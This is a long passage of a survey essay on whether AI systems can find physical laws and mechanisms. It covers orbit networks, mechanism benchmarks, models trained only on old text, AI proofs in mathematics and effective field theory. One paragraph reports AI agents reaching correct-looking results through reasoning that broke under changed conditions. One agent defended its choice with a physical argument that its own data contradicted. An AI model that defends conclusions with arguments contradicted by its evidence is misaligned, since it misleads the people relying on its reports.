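Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on one another out of their simulation and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A network could therefore predict the orbits perfectly by fitting ellipses, without learning anything about forces. In the real solar system, however, small departures from Kepler's laws, such as the effect of Jupiter's mass on its period, carry information about forces.

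The orbits also contain almost no information about each planet's mass, because the mass cancels out of the planet's own motion. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true forces from each system in the larger force test, which is enough to determine the masses' contribution to the remaining forces. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the paths because both bodies move visibly. That network did no better, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/e^r.

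Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, about the bins, in *From Kepler to Newton*. They examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released. Nothing in its setup indicated that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, so it had to learn the order of all 7,000 bins from examples. Even after 20 billion words, its internal map of space was blurred, and a network cannot calculate the distance between two bodies without locating them accurately. Adding data helped less and less, but reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. This weakens the suggestion that Vafa's network was simply too small.

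Liu and colleagues then gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors did not build up. These networks predicted better than the ones that used bins. The information in their internal signals depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, the size and shape of the ellipse could be read off the signals almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. With two positions, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

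The Newtonian result depends heavily on the set-up. If no force acted, a planet would repeat its last step, so two positions would give the third. Gravity changes the step by roughly the acceleration times the square of the time interval. A network that accurately predicts the third position from only two has to supply that correction, which is proportional to the force per unit mass. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law has this form. The choice worked because every star in their simulation had the same mass. If the masses had differed, two positions would not have been enough to determine each star's pull.

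Liu and colleagues searched for the force among the network's internal signals instead of repeating Vafa's test. Such a search can show that the information is present, but not that the network would use it on a new task. Their work shows that a general-purpose network can come to represent a force if its designers limit its input, which is consistent with the finding that accurate prediction alone does not produce such a representation. The Keplerian networks were more accurate, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the version without the force.

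### Asking for the mechanism

Nobody asked the orbit networks for a law, but AI agents can be asked for one directly. Zihan Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University did this in MechBench, a test they published in September 2026. The test gives separate scores for finding the phenomenological law, which relates the quantities the agent can observe, and the mechanism behind it, meaning the hidden parts and how they interact.

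Yu's team started from 16 families of real mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. They altered each in scientifically sensible ways so that an agent could not recite a textbook answer. This produced 512 problems, including a core set of 80 for closer study. The agent sees observations and some scientific background. To check its mechanism, the team asks it for a hidden quantity that the law alone does not determine, such as a planet's acceleration towards its star. The team also looked for rival mechanisms that would produce the same observations, and removed any problem that had one. 机器之心 reports these scores on the core set.

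| Model | Law found | Mechanism found | Mechanism missed when the law was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex agent | 35.0% | 13.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 47.5% | 43.1% |

Even when the team gave it the correct law, the agent using GPT-5.6 Sol found the mechanism in only 45 per cent of the core problems. On the hardest problems, which combined five alterations, GPT-6 Astra found half the laws but only an eighth of the complete mechanisms.

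Between the two models, however, the rate for laws doubled and the rate for mechanisms more than tripled, so the gap looks like a difference in difficulty rather than a fixed barrier. MechBench is also easier than real physics in one respect, because it excludes problems in which two mechanisms fit equally well. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models* (2026) argues that such ties are normal in the complicated data sets where machine learning does best.

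A second test, *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), covers 14 fields. An agent studies data and writes an explanation of the mechanism in words. Another language model then uses the explanation to predict how the system would respond under conditions that the agent never saw. On the 180 hard problems, the model predicted the direction of change correctly 51 per cent of the time when it used explanations from the best agent, again Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 83 per cent with a correct description of the mechanism and 40 per cent with a description taken from an unrelated problem. The agents also overlooked evidence in their data. When they received summaries of how the responses varied, their scores rose by 10 points.

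### When the missing law matters

GraphCast contains no explicit equations, but that hardly matters for forecasting tomorrow's weather. Tomorrow will resemble days in the training data, nobody plans to intervene in the atmosphere, and forecasters can check the result by tomorrow evening. A law becomes valuable when one of these conditions fails.

The difference between predicting well and containing the law is clearest under new conditions. Kepler's third law, fitted to the Sun's planets, leaves out the Sun's mass because it was the same for all of them. Newton's theory includes it. Around a star twice as heavy, a planet at the Earth's distance would take 258 days to complete an orbit, but Kepler's formula would still give 365. Liu and colleagues speculate that their Newtonian networks would work better in unfamiliar situations than their Keplerian ones.

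A model that predicts well may also fail when someone intervenes in the system. A barometer falls before a storm, so a network trained on barometer readings could forecast storms, but pushing the needle up by hand would not keep the rain away. We can't always tell a cause from a sign using only records of an undisturbed system. The benchmark *Unsatz* (2026) therefore scores an agent's model on its predictions outside the range of its data, after an intervention, and over long periods.

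Scientists can also apply an explicit law in other fields and compare it with other theories. *Unsatz* gives the example of a rate that rises with supply and then levels off. The same formula describes enzymes processing a chemical, microbes taking up nutrients and predators eating prey, so a scientist who finds it in one of these settings can try it in the others. Einstein could see the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity because Newton's law was an explicit formula. A network that predicted every planet's motion correctly would not have shown him that conflict. Shalyt and colleagues cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who wrote that a theory relating only inputs to outputs lacks "conceptual handles". If the predictions of such a model fail, scientists can only retrain it.

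People can also check an explicit law, or the reasoning behind it, before relying on it. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents reached results that looked right through reasoning that failed when conditions changed. This happened in 4 of 20 runs with the main model and 4 of 8 with others. One agent defended its choice of what to measure with a physical argument that its own data contradicted. A reader could catch that mistake only because the agent had written the argument down.

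### Systems that may have no short law

A predictor without a law may still be the best that anyone can have. Since the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find out what they will do faster than by working through every step. Wolfram's favourite example is a row of cells, each black or white, that follows a rule known as rule 30. A cell in the next row is black if its left neighbour is black or if at least one of the other two (the cell itself and its right neighbour) is black, but not if both of these are true. Write 1 for black and 0 for white, begin with a single black cell, and the rows run

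1, 111, 11001, 1101111, 110010001.

The middle cells in the rows of Rule 30 are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continue with no visible pattern. In 2019, when Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a shortcut exists, the only known way to find the value of the middle cell in the millionth row was to work through the rows. For a lone planet circling a star, by contrast, a formula gives the position a million years from now without calculating the years in between.

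Rule 30 has a very short law, but there seems to be no short way to calculate the outcome from it. If a system were irreducible in this sense, a neural network could not predict it quickly either, so the success of a fast predictor is evidence of at least an approximate shortcut. GraphCast's speed suggests that much of the next ten days' weather can be predicted without fully calculating how the air moves, although details further ahead might require the full calculation. Wolfram's idea explains why some predictions fail, but it does less to explain why a model might predict well and still be hard to turn into a law.

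Shalyt and colleagues offer a better explanation for that. Simple laws usually appear where scales separate, so that a few numbers summarize the effects of everything happening at shorter distances. In many materials, the effects of the electrons don't separate in this way, and the same is true of much of chemistry and biology. They write that without this separation, looking for an elegant law may be "a hopeless pursuit", and accurate prediction without explanation may be the best result possible. AlphaFold may be such a case. It draws on comparisons between a protein and its relatives in other species, so part of what it has learned may be about evolutionary history, which nobody expects to fit in a formula.

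A formula can be useful in many places without being a universal law, like the one for enzymes and predators. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats laws as mechanisms of exceptionally wide scope, and allows for fields that have mechanisms but no general law. Whether there is a law can also depend on the level of description. The quantum equation for the electrons in an iron atom is short, but iron's spectrum has thousands of lines and no formula like Balmer's for hydrogen.

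### Undiscovered or absent?

Failing to find a short law proves very little about whether one exists. Computer scientists showed in the 1960s that no program can work out the length of the shortest description for every set of data. That length also depends on the vocabulary that the search uses.

There are still useful signs, such as how accuracy grows with the length of the formula. For the periods of the planets, the formula a × √a removed nearly all the error at once, and longer formulas brought no useful improvement. If accuracy instead rises slowly with each added term and never levels off, a short law in that vocabulary is unlikely.

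A network can give a similar sign without a formula. Its designers can force all its information through a few internal numbers, as Raban Iten and colleagues did in 2020 and Li and colleagues did later. Two numbers were enough to predict the directions of the Sun and Mars. If predictions stay accurate with so few numbers, a simple description probably exists. If they get steadily worse as the designers allow fewer numbers, many variables matter. Researchers could apply this test to successful predictors in other fields, though the network may still do a complicated calculation before or after those few numbers.

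Data produced by several laws acting together can also seem to follow no law. The method in *Physical Law Ecology* (2026) estimates how many mechanisms are at work before it searches for equations. It uses a criterion like Akaike's, but the penalty for each parameter grows with the amount of data. On measurements of a rubber-like material, an ordinary PySR search wasted much of its effort on near copies, and four of its five best formulas were the same power law with different exponents. A search for one formula could easily miss a system in which one mechanism gradually gives way to another.

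The most direct check is to measure how often a search misses a law that is known to exist. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) does this in artificial universes and scores prediction and mechanism separately, so a model can pass on prediction and fail on mechanism. If a method nearly always found planted laws in systems as large and noisy as a real one, its failure to find a law in the real one would be meaningful evidence that none exists. GPT-6 Astra missed more than a quarter of the planted laws in MechBench's core set and more than half of the mechanisms, so its failure to find a law in nature would be weak evidence.

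## Can AI systems find new physics by extending theory?

The tests in which GPT-6 Astra missed more than half of the mechanisms gave it data to explain. A machine might instead work as Dirac did, changing the mathematics of a theory and then asking what the change means in nature. In 2009 the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams doubted that machines could do this, writing that "we see no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution", meaning a change in the basic concepts of a science (quoted in Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*).

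### The missing jump

Zahavy made a more detailed case in a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. He argues that language models are good at induction because they learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, and that they are quickly becoming good at deduction. But he argues that neither kind of reasoning would have produced general relativity, because Newton's predictions had almost no error for induction to work on, and deduction can't produce the axioms it starts from.

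Zahavy concedes that deduction can achieve a good deal. He thinks a model that searched the literature for inconsistencies could have noticed that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations. Given the physical assumptions that Einstein had in 1915, it could plausibly have derived the rest of general relativity. It might also have found Einstein's mistake about weak gravity by dropping one assumption after another until the contradiction disappeared.

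Zahavy thinks a language model could not have supplied the equivalence principle. On his account, Einstein reached it by imagining what a physicist in a windowless lift would feel, and a language model has no sensations to draw on. He therefore recommends world models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which learn to simulate physical surroundings and let a user act in them. A video generator shows an apple falling because apples usually fall in its training videos, but Einstein's thought experiment needs a simulation in which one can cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

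Critics dispute the idea that this kind of reasoning needs a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points to Richard Feynman's later route to Einstein's equations. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory and supposed that a particle carries gravity, as the photon carries electromagnetism. Gravity has a long range, so the particle has no mass. Masses attract one another, which rules out the photon's spin of one, because a spin-one particle makes like charges repel. Gravity bends light, which rules out a spin of zero. That leaves spin two, and a massless spin-two particle that interacts consistently with all energy, including its own, has to obey Einstein's equations.

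This derivation does not use the thought experiment about falling. But Feynman had quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1915, and he knew that gravity bends light, which Eddington measured in 1919. His derivation shows that a physicist can do without the thought experiment, but not that anyone could have done so in 1915.

Another critic, Michael Farmer, suggests that the equivalence principle may have come from recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which can be done on paper. The algebra supports this. In Newton's mechanics, a body falls with acceleration (m₁/m₂)g, where m₁ is the mass that gravity pulls on and m₂ is the mass that resists a push. Inside a box accelerating upwards at g, far from any planet, every loose object seems to accelerate downwards at g. If m₁ = m₂, the two expressions are identical, and a program that compares formulas could find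 the match.

Physicists before Einstein had these expressions for two centuries and knew what falling felt like, but they did not build a new theory of gravity from them. In 1907 Einstein needed a relativistic theory of gravity, and the match offered a way to get one. Having this reason to care about the match seems to have helped him more than knowing the sensation of falling.

Kaiser and colleagues respond to the worry that a language model's words refer to nothing by arguing that a term such as "force" gets its meaning from the community that uses it. On this view, an agent that uses the term correctly can propose a theory that others understand, whatever happens inside the agent. Kaiser and colleagues also argue that new concepts come from combining old ones. Einstein's spacetime, for example, joined existing ideas of space and time to the geometry of curved spaces.

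Balani and Panda accept Zahavy's conclusion for a different reason. They point out that Planck imagined no bodily experience when he introduced his energy portions. He introduced them because classical theory predicted infinite energy, which he could not accept. A language model is under no such pressure, since a false sentence takes as much electricity to generate as a true one.

Their history follows the textbook story, but Planck was working backwards from a formula that already fitted the measurements. They show mathematically that a model's uncertainty about its next word depends only on its weights and the text before it. This is true but proves little, because when an agent tests a theory and the test fails, the failure becomes part of that text and can change what the agent does next.

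The dispute remains open. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls the supposed limit "debated" because laboratories have confirmed some predictions made by systems such as Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses.

### Three categories of discovery

Shalyt and colleagues reach a less absolute verdict by sorting discoveries into three categories.

| Category | Human examples | AI examples, July 2026 |
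|---|---|---|
| New solution or capability | Transistors | Protein shapes; weather forecasts |
| New equation or law | Kepler's laws; the Higgs mechanism | The dark matter formula; formulas for particle scattering |
| New mathematical framework or principle | Calculus; general relativity | None |

They do not think that machines lack creativity, since a computer can generate any number of new ideas. Judging which idea is worth years of work is much harder, and researchers rarely write down how they do it, so a model has little to learn from. Training also pushes language models towards the consensus of a field, whereas a revolutionary idea looks wrong to the field at first, as Yang–Mills theory did for years.

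The third category is narrower than mathematics-first discovery. Shalyt and colleagues put the Higgs mechanism in the second category, but they also count it, like Dirac's equation, among the advances that began from principles. An AI system could therefore make a mathematics-first discovery without the harder step of inventing a new framework.

The best-known AI result in theoretical physics since July, a calculation of particle scattering, belongs in the first category. At the end of November, Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) described AI in physics as a powerful research assistant that summarises papers, checks calculations and tries out ideas. The Greek report draws on The New York Times.

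### Models that have never read about relativity

It is hard to tell whether a current model could have thought of relativity, because its training text is full of relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could have learned from its training data the idea that Zahavy thinks no language model can produce. It would still have to find the geometry and the field equations, but Zahavy mostly concedes that language models could do this. Testing whether a model can make the jump to that idea requires a cutoff before 1907.

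Michael Hla described GPT-1900 in March 2026 under the title *Machina Mirabilis*, and Shalyt and colleagues cite it as an attempt at Hassabis's test. They describe a task in which the model gets observations from before relativity, along with the requirement that a theory be consistent, and has to propose principles like Einstein's. GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from English text written up to 1900. It then learned to answer questions from examples that modern language models had written freely. Such examples can carry modern assumptions into a model trained on old text, even if they mention no modern facts.

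A larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion adjustable numbers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. That cutoff is too late to test whether a model could discover relativity, but it would suit a test of whether one could predict the anti-electron, which Dirac proposed in 1931.

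Later information also proved hard to keep out of Talkie's training data. Levine and colleagues wrote a filter to catch documents containing anachronisms, but an earlier, smaller version could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can enter through new introductions and footnotes in old books, and modern text-recognition software sometimes inserts modern facts into the pages it transcribes.

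Later training also introduced modern influence. The team used examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach Talkie to converse, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold conversations with it. After this training, the smaller version talked in lists.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They let their model, TypewriterLM, learn only from answers made of words in the old passages and a short list of common words. They asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025, and TypewriterLM could still describe a few events after its cutoff, including the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced that leak to a journal founded before 1913, whose later volumes were all dated to the year of the first. This would be a serious fault in a physics test, since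 a physics journal founded in the nineteenth century could introduce general relativity in the same way.

The table gives their results for events and for a set of grade-school science questions, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. The science scores are for the versions without conversational training.

| Model | Cutoff | Adjustable numbers | Events before cutoff described correctly | Events after cutoff described correctly | Harder science questions |
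|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | – | – | 51.6% |

The low leakage figures are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem. A model that reproduces only an eighth of the events from its own training period would reproduce few later ones even if its training data had included them.

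GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school questions. If such a model fails to find relativity, we learn nothing about whether language models can make such a discovery, because it could not have understood the physics that Einstein started from. The modern wording of the questions explains only part of the poor performance. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, reports scores on knowledge questions of 22.6 for Talkie and 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

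The historical models also had poor training material for physics. A collection of scientific papers made up 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, though the rest included science books. Both TypewriterLM and Talkie were trained almost entirely on English text, whereas Planck and Einstein published mainly in German.

Scale will help only up to a point, because the supply of text from before 1911 is fixed. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That is several generations behind current models, and one generation can matter a lot, as it did for OpenAI's models on *DiscoverPhysics*. We could therefore conclude little about the largest modern models if a historical model failed, but a success would be strong evidence, provided that no later text had leaked into its training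 data.

### Disguise and other tests

The alternative is to use a modern model and hide from it what the problem is. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this with a 20-billion-parameter model. The model had to identify which of two explanations of the same facts reinterpreted them, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted the formulas that Hendrik Lorentz had explained with an aether. The test used three historical episodes and two invented ones.

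The model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time with the real names given, but only 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when every name was replaced. Relativity was the exception at 100 per cent, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The model had apparently been recognising the episodes. But 20 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the result is more useful for designing such tests than for judging what the best systems can do.

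Five researchers in Canada, Israel, Denmark and the United States have proposed a fuller procedure, the Einstein Test. An expert committee picks a past breakthrough without telling the system's developers which one. The committee assembles everything known before it, and the system trains only on that material. The system can request experiments, and a team of experts supplies the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. The system passes if its final answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

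Letting the system ask for data makes the test closer to real research than a single prompt would be. The difficult part is posing the problem without giving away the answer. The proposers suggest asking a system with a cutoff before 1905 to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But physicists had not been trying to explain time dilation before Einstein's theory predicted it, so the question would be a large hint. Even from a neutral question, the system would learn that there is something to find, which nobody could tell Einstein in 1907.

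### What AI has proved

The strongest evidence that machines can extend abstract theory comes from mathematics. Shalyt and colleagues mention two results from 2026. An internal OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a proposed condition under which polynomial equations can be reversed by other polynomials. Mathematicians found the counterexample hard to understand at first, then worked out the geometry behind it and extended it to an infinite family of counterexamples.

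In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

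Finding these proofs took more than deduction, although Zahavy could call them deductions because each conclusion follows from accepted axioms. Nobody finds a long proof by deducing everything that follows from the axioms. The prover has to guess which intermediate statements would help and sometimes define new objects, and this kind of guess is much like the abduction he thinks is missing. The proofs show that a machine can find ideas that people had missed for a century and a half, but not that it can choose new axioms, because in each case people had already stated the question and the axioms stayed the same.

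Nor does a proof show who had the idea. Mossel, in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that outsiders can't verify that an AI finding is new if they can't search the text that the model learned from. There is already a dispute of this sort about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, for which OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it, according to Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*

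### A challenge from particle physics

Physicists describe particle collisions with scattering amplitudes, formulas that give the probability of each outcome. Shalyt and colleagues' second category of AI results includes amplitude formulas that language models helped to find. They cite two papers from early 2026 by Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, which show that certain amplitudes for gluons, and the corresponding ones for gravitons, are not zero.

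The history of a later result is easier to follow. Matt von Hippel, a physicist who is now a science writer, tells it in *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You* and the surrounding posts on his blog, 4gravitons. The calculation was the amplitude for six particles at nine loops in a theory called N = 4 super Yang–Mills. At a conference in June, when it was still unsolved, Anastasia Volovich called it "a benchmark" for judging any AI takeover of the field. Von Hippel repeated the challenge on his blog because he expected the calculation to need more computing power than academics have, and he wanted to see whether an AI system could find a way around that limit.

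Anthropic's Claude Science solved it within weeks for about $1,000, using a publicly available model. It followed a method that specialists had developed over several papers, and needed no workaround because the calculation turned out to be feasible. In this kind of method, theorists write down a general formula with many unknown numbers, then fix those numbers by requiring the formula to obey symmetries and match known limiting cases. Claude's contribution was to write the code and carry out the long calculation without errors. Von Hippel had thought this was possible, but doubts that it would have been six months earlier.

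4gravitons describes the answer as particularly easy to verify. Another group obtained most of it at about the same time with much less help from AI. Von Hippel had not seen the model's logs, and Anthropic paid him to write about the result for its site, though he says the payment did not change his conclusions.

This is an advance in theoretical physics, but not new physics in the sense that the positron was. The theory is a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force, with extra supersymmetry that makes its formulas unusually tidy, and no known particles obey it. The formula describes what the theory implies, so experiments could not confirm or refute it.

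### Searching backwards from measured coefficients

One existing method combines the data-first and mathematics-first ways, and computers can do much of it. An effective field theory describes physics up to some energy without saying what happens above it. Theorists choose the known particles and symmetries and write down every term that those symmetries allow. For the Standard Model the result looks like this:

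Standard Model + (1/Λ) × c₀O₀ + (1/Λ²) × (c₁O₁ + c₂O₂ + …) + …

Each O is a possible interaction, each c is a free parameter that sets its strength, and Λ is the energy at which unknown heavier particles would appear. Terms with more powers of 1/Λ matter less at low energy, so theorists can stop after the first few. In 1986 Wilfried Buchmüller and Daniel Wyler listed 80 interactions at the 1/Λ² level that conserve the total number of protons and neutrons. In 2010 Grzadkowski and colleagues showed that only 59 of them are independent for one family of particles.

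Physicists then fit the coefficients to measurements. A coefficient that differs from zero is a sign of something heavier, but it doesn't identify what. Fermi's theory of beta decay is the standard example. It has one coefficient, G, measured as 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV². If a heavy particle of mass M carries the force, and it interacts with strength g, then

G = √2 g²/(8M²), which gives M = 123 GeV × g.

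A particle with a mass of 40 GeV and a coupling g = 0.33 would give the same beta decays as one with a mass of 400 GeV and g = 3.3. The real W has a mass of 80 GeV and g = 0.65, and physicists needed other measurements of the weak force to work out these values before they produced the particle.

The same problem arises today with neutrinos. At the first level, 1/Λ, the symmetries allow only one kind of term, as Steven Weinberg pointed out in 1979, and it gives neutrinos a mass of roughly c₀ × (174 GeV)²/Λ. Neutrinos do have mass, and if c₀ is about 1 and the heaviest neutrino weighs 0.05 electronvolts, Λ is about 6 × 10¹⁴ GeV. In the simplest models, any one of three kinds of heavy particle could produce this term. The term may also be absent, in which case neutrinos would get their masses as electrons do. Experimenters are looking for a rare nuclear decay that could happen only if neutrinos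 are their own antiparticles, as the term implies.

Deriving the low-energy terms from a given deeper theory used to be long and error-prone work. Shalyt and colleagues point to two programs, matchmakereft and Matchete, that now automate much of it. They also point to an effort to work backwards from a desired low-energy theory. A computer varies the symmetries and types of field in a candidate deeper theory, calculates the low-energy form of each version, and keeps those that match.

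The survey's example is a search by Lifshitz and Kaminer for theories in flat space that look like curved space at low energy. Such theories would be candidates for quantum gravity. Kaminer co-wrote the survey, and the search is still in preparation. Feynman's route to general relativity also began in flat space.

Most of this is ordinary computer algebra. Shalyt and colleagues want AI agents to direct it by proposing symmetries and fields, while the algebra programs reject any inconsistent combination. An agent would then get quick, reliable feedback on each guess, as AI systems did when they learned to prove theorems. The approach requires only a supply of guesses and a way to reject bad ones, so an agent wouldn't need physical sensations or a thought experiment like Einstein's elevator.

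The search has two weaknesses. First, physicists have not firmly established that any of the 59 coefficients differs from zero, so the measurements mostly rule theories out and give little guidance on where to look. Second, the search can find only what its starting list contains. A list of every correction allowed by Newton's ideas of space and time would not have included curved spacetime, because those ideas exclude it.

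### What proof can check and what only experiment can

A machine could check parts of this process by itself, however the ideas arise.

| Step | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Two accepted theories contradict each other | Proof |
| The list of terms is complete and contains no repeats | Proof |
| A deeper theory produces those terms at low energy | Calculation or proof |
| The values of the coefficients | Measurement |
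| The assumed symmetries hold in nature | Experiment |
| Nature uses this deeper theory and not another that gives the same terms | Experiment, usually at higher energy or on an effect where the two differ |

A proof checker would immediately catch mistakes like the 21 surplus interactions in the 1986 list, though physicists took 24 years to publish a corrected one. But a checker such as Lean takes its axioms as given. Shalyt and colleagues suggest a system in which an AI instead proposes temporary axioms, derives their consequences, and revises the axioms when the consequences contradict one another or the data. Contradictions would then provide an error signal, which Newton's accurate predictions did not.

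That would help with conflicts like the one between Newton's gravity and special relativity, but not with choosing between two consistent theories. According to Newpost, Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, told The New York Times that a theory has to be tested against nature because it can be entirely consistent and still not describe it. SU(5) was such a theory, and the evidence against its simplest version came only from measurements.

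The Navier–Stokes result also shows a gap between mathematics and physics. OpenAI's proof establishes that a smooth external force can drive the speeds in the equations to infinity. Real water can't reach infinite speed, because it is made of molecules and the equations stop describing it long before then. The proof is correct about the equations, and so it also shows where they must fail as physics.

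Quantum gravity may be even harder, because rival theories differ mostly in predictions that nobody can test. Von Hippel calls it "a question of which bullets you're willing to bite", not one of technical skill. If so, a system that is much better at calculation would give physicists more consistent theories to choose from without helping them choose. Experiments also take time. No human or AI theorist could have shortened the 22 years over which Super-Kamiokande collected the data for its limit on the proton's lifetime.
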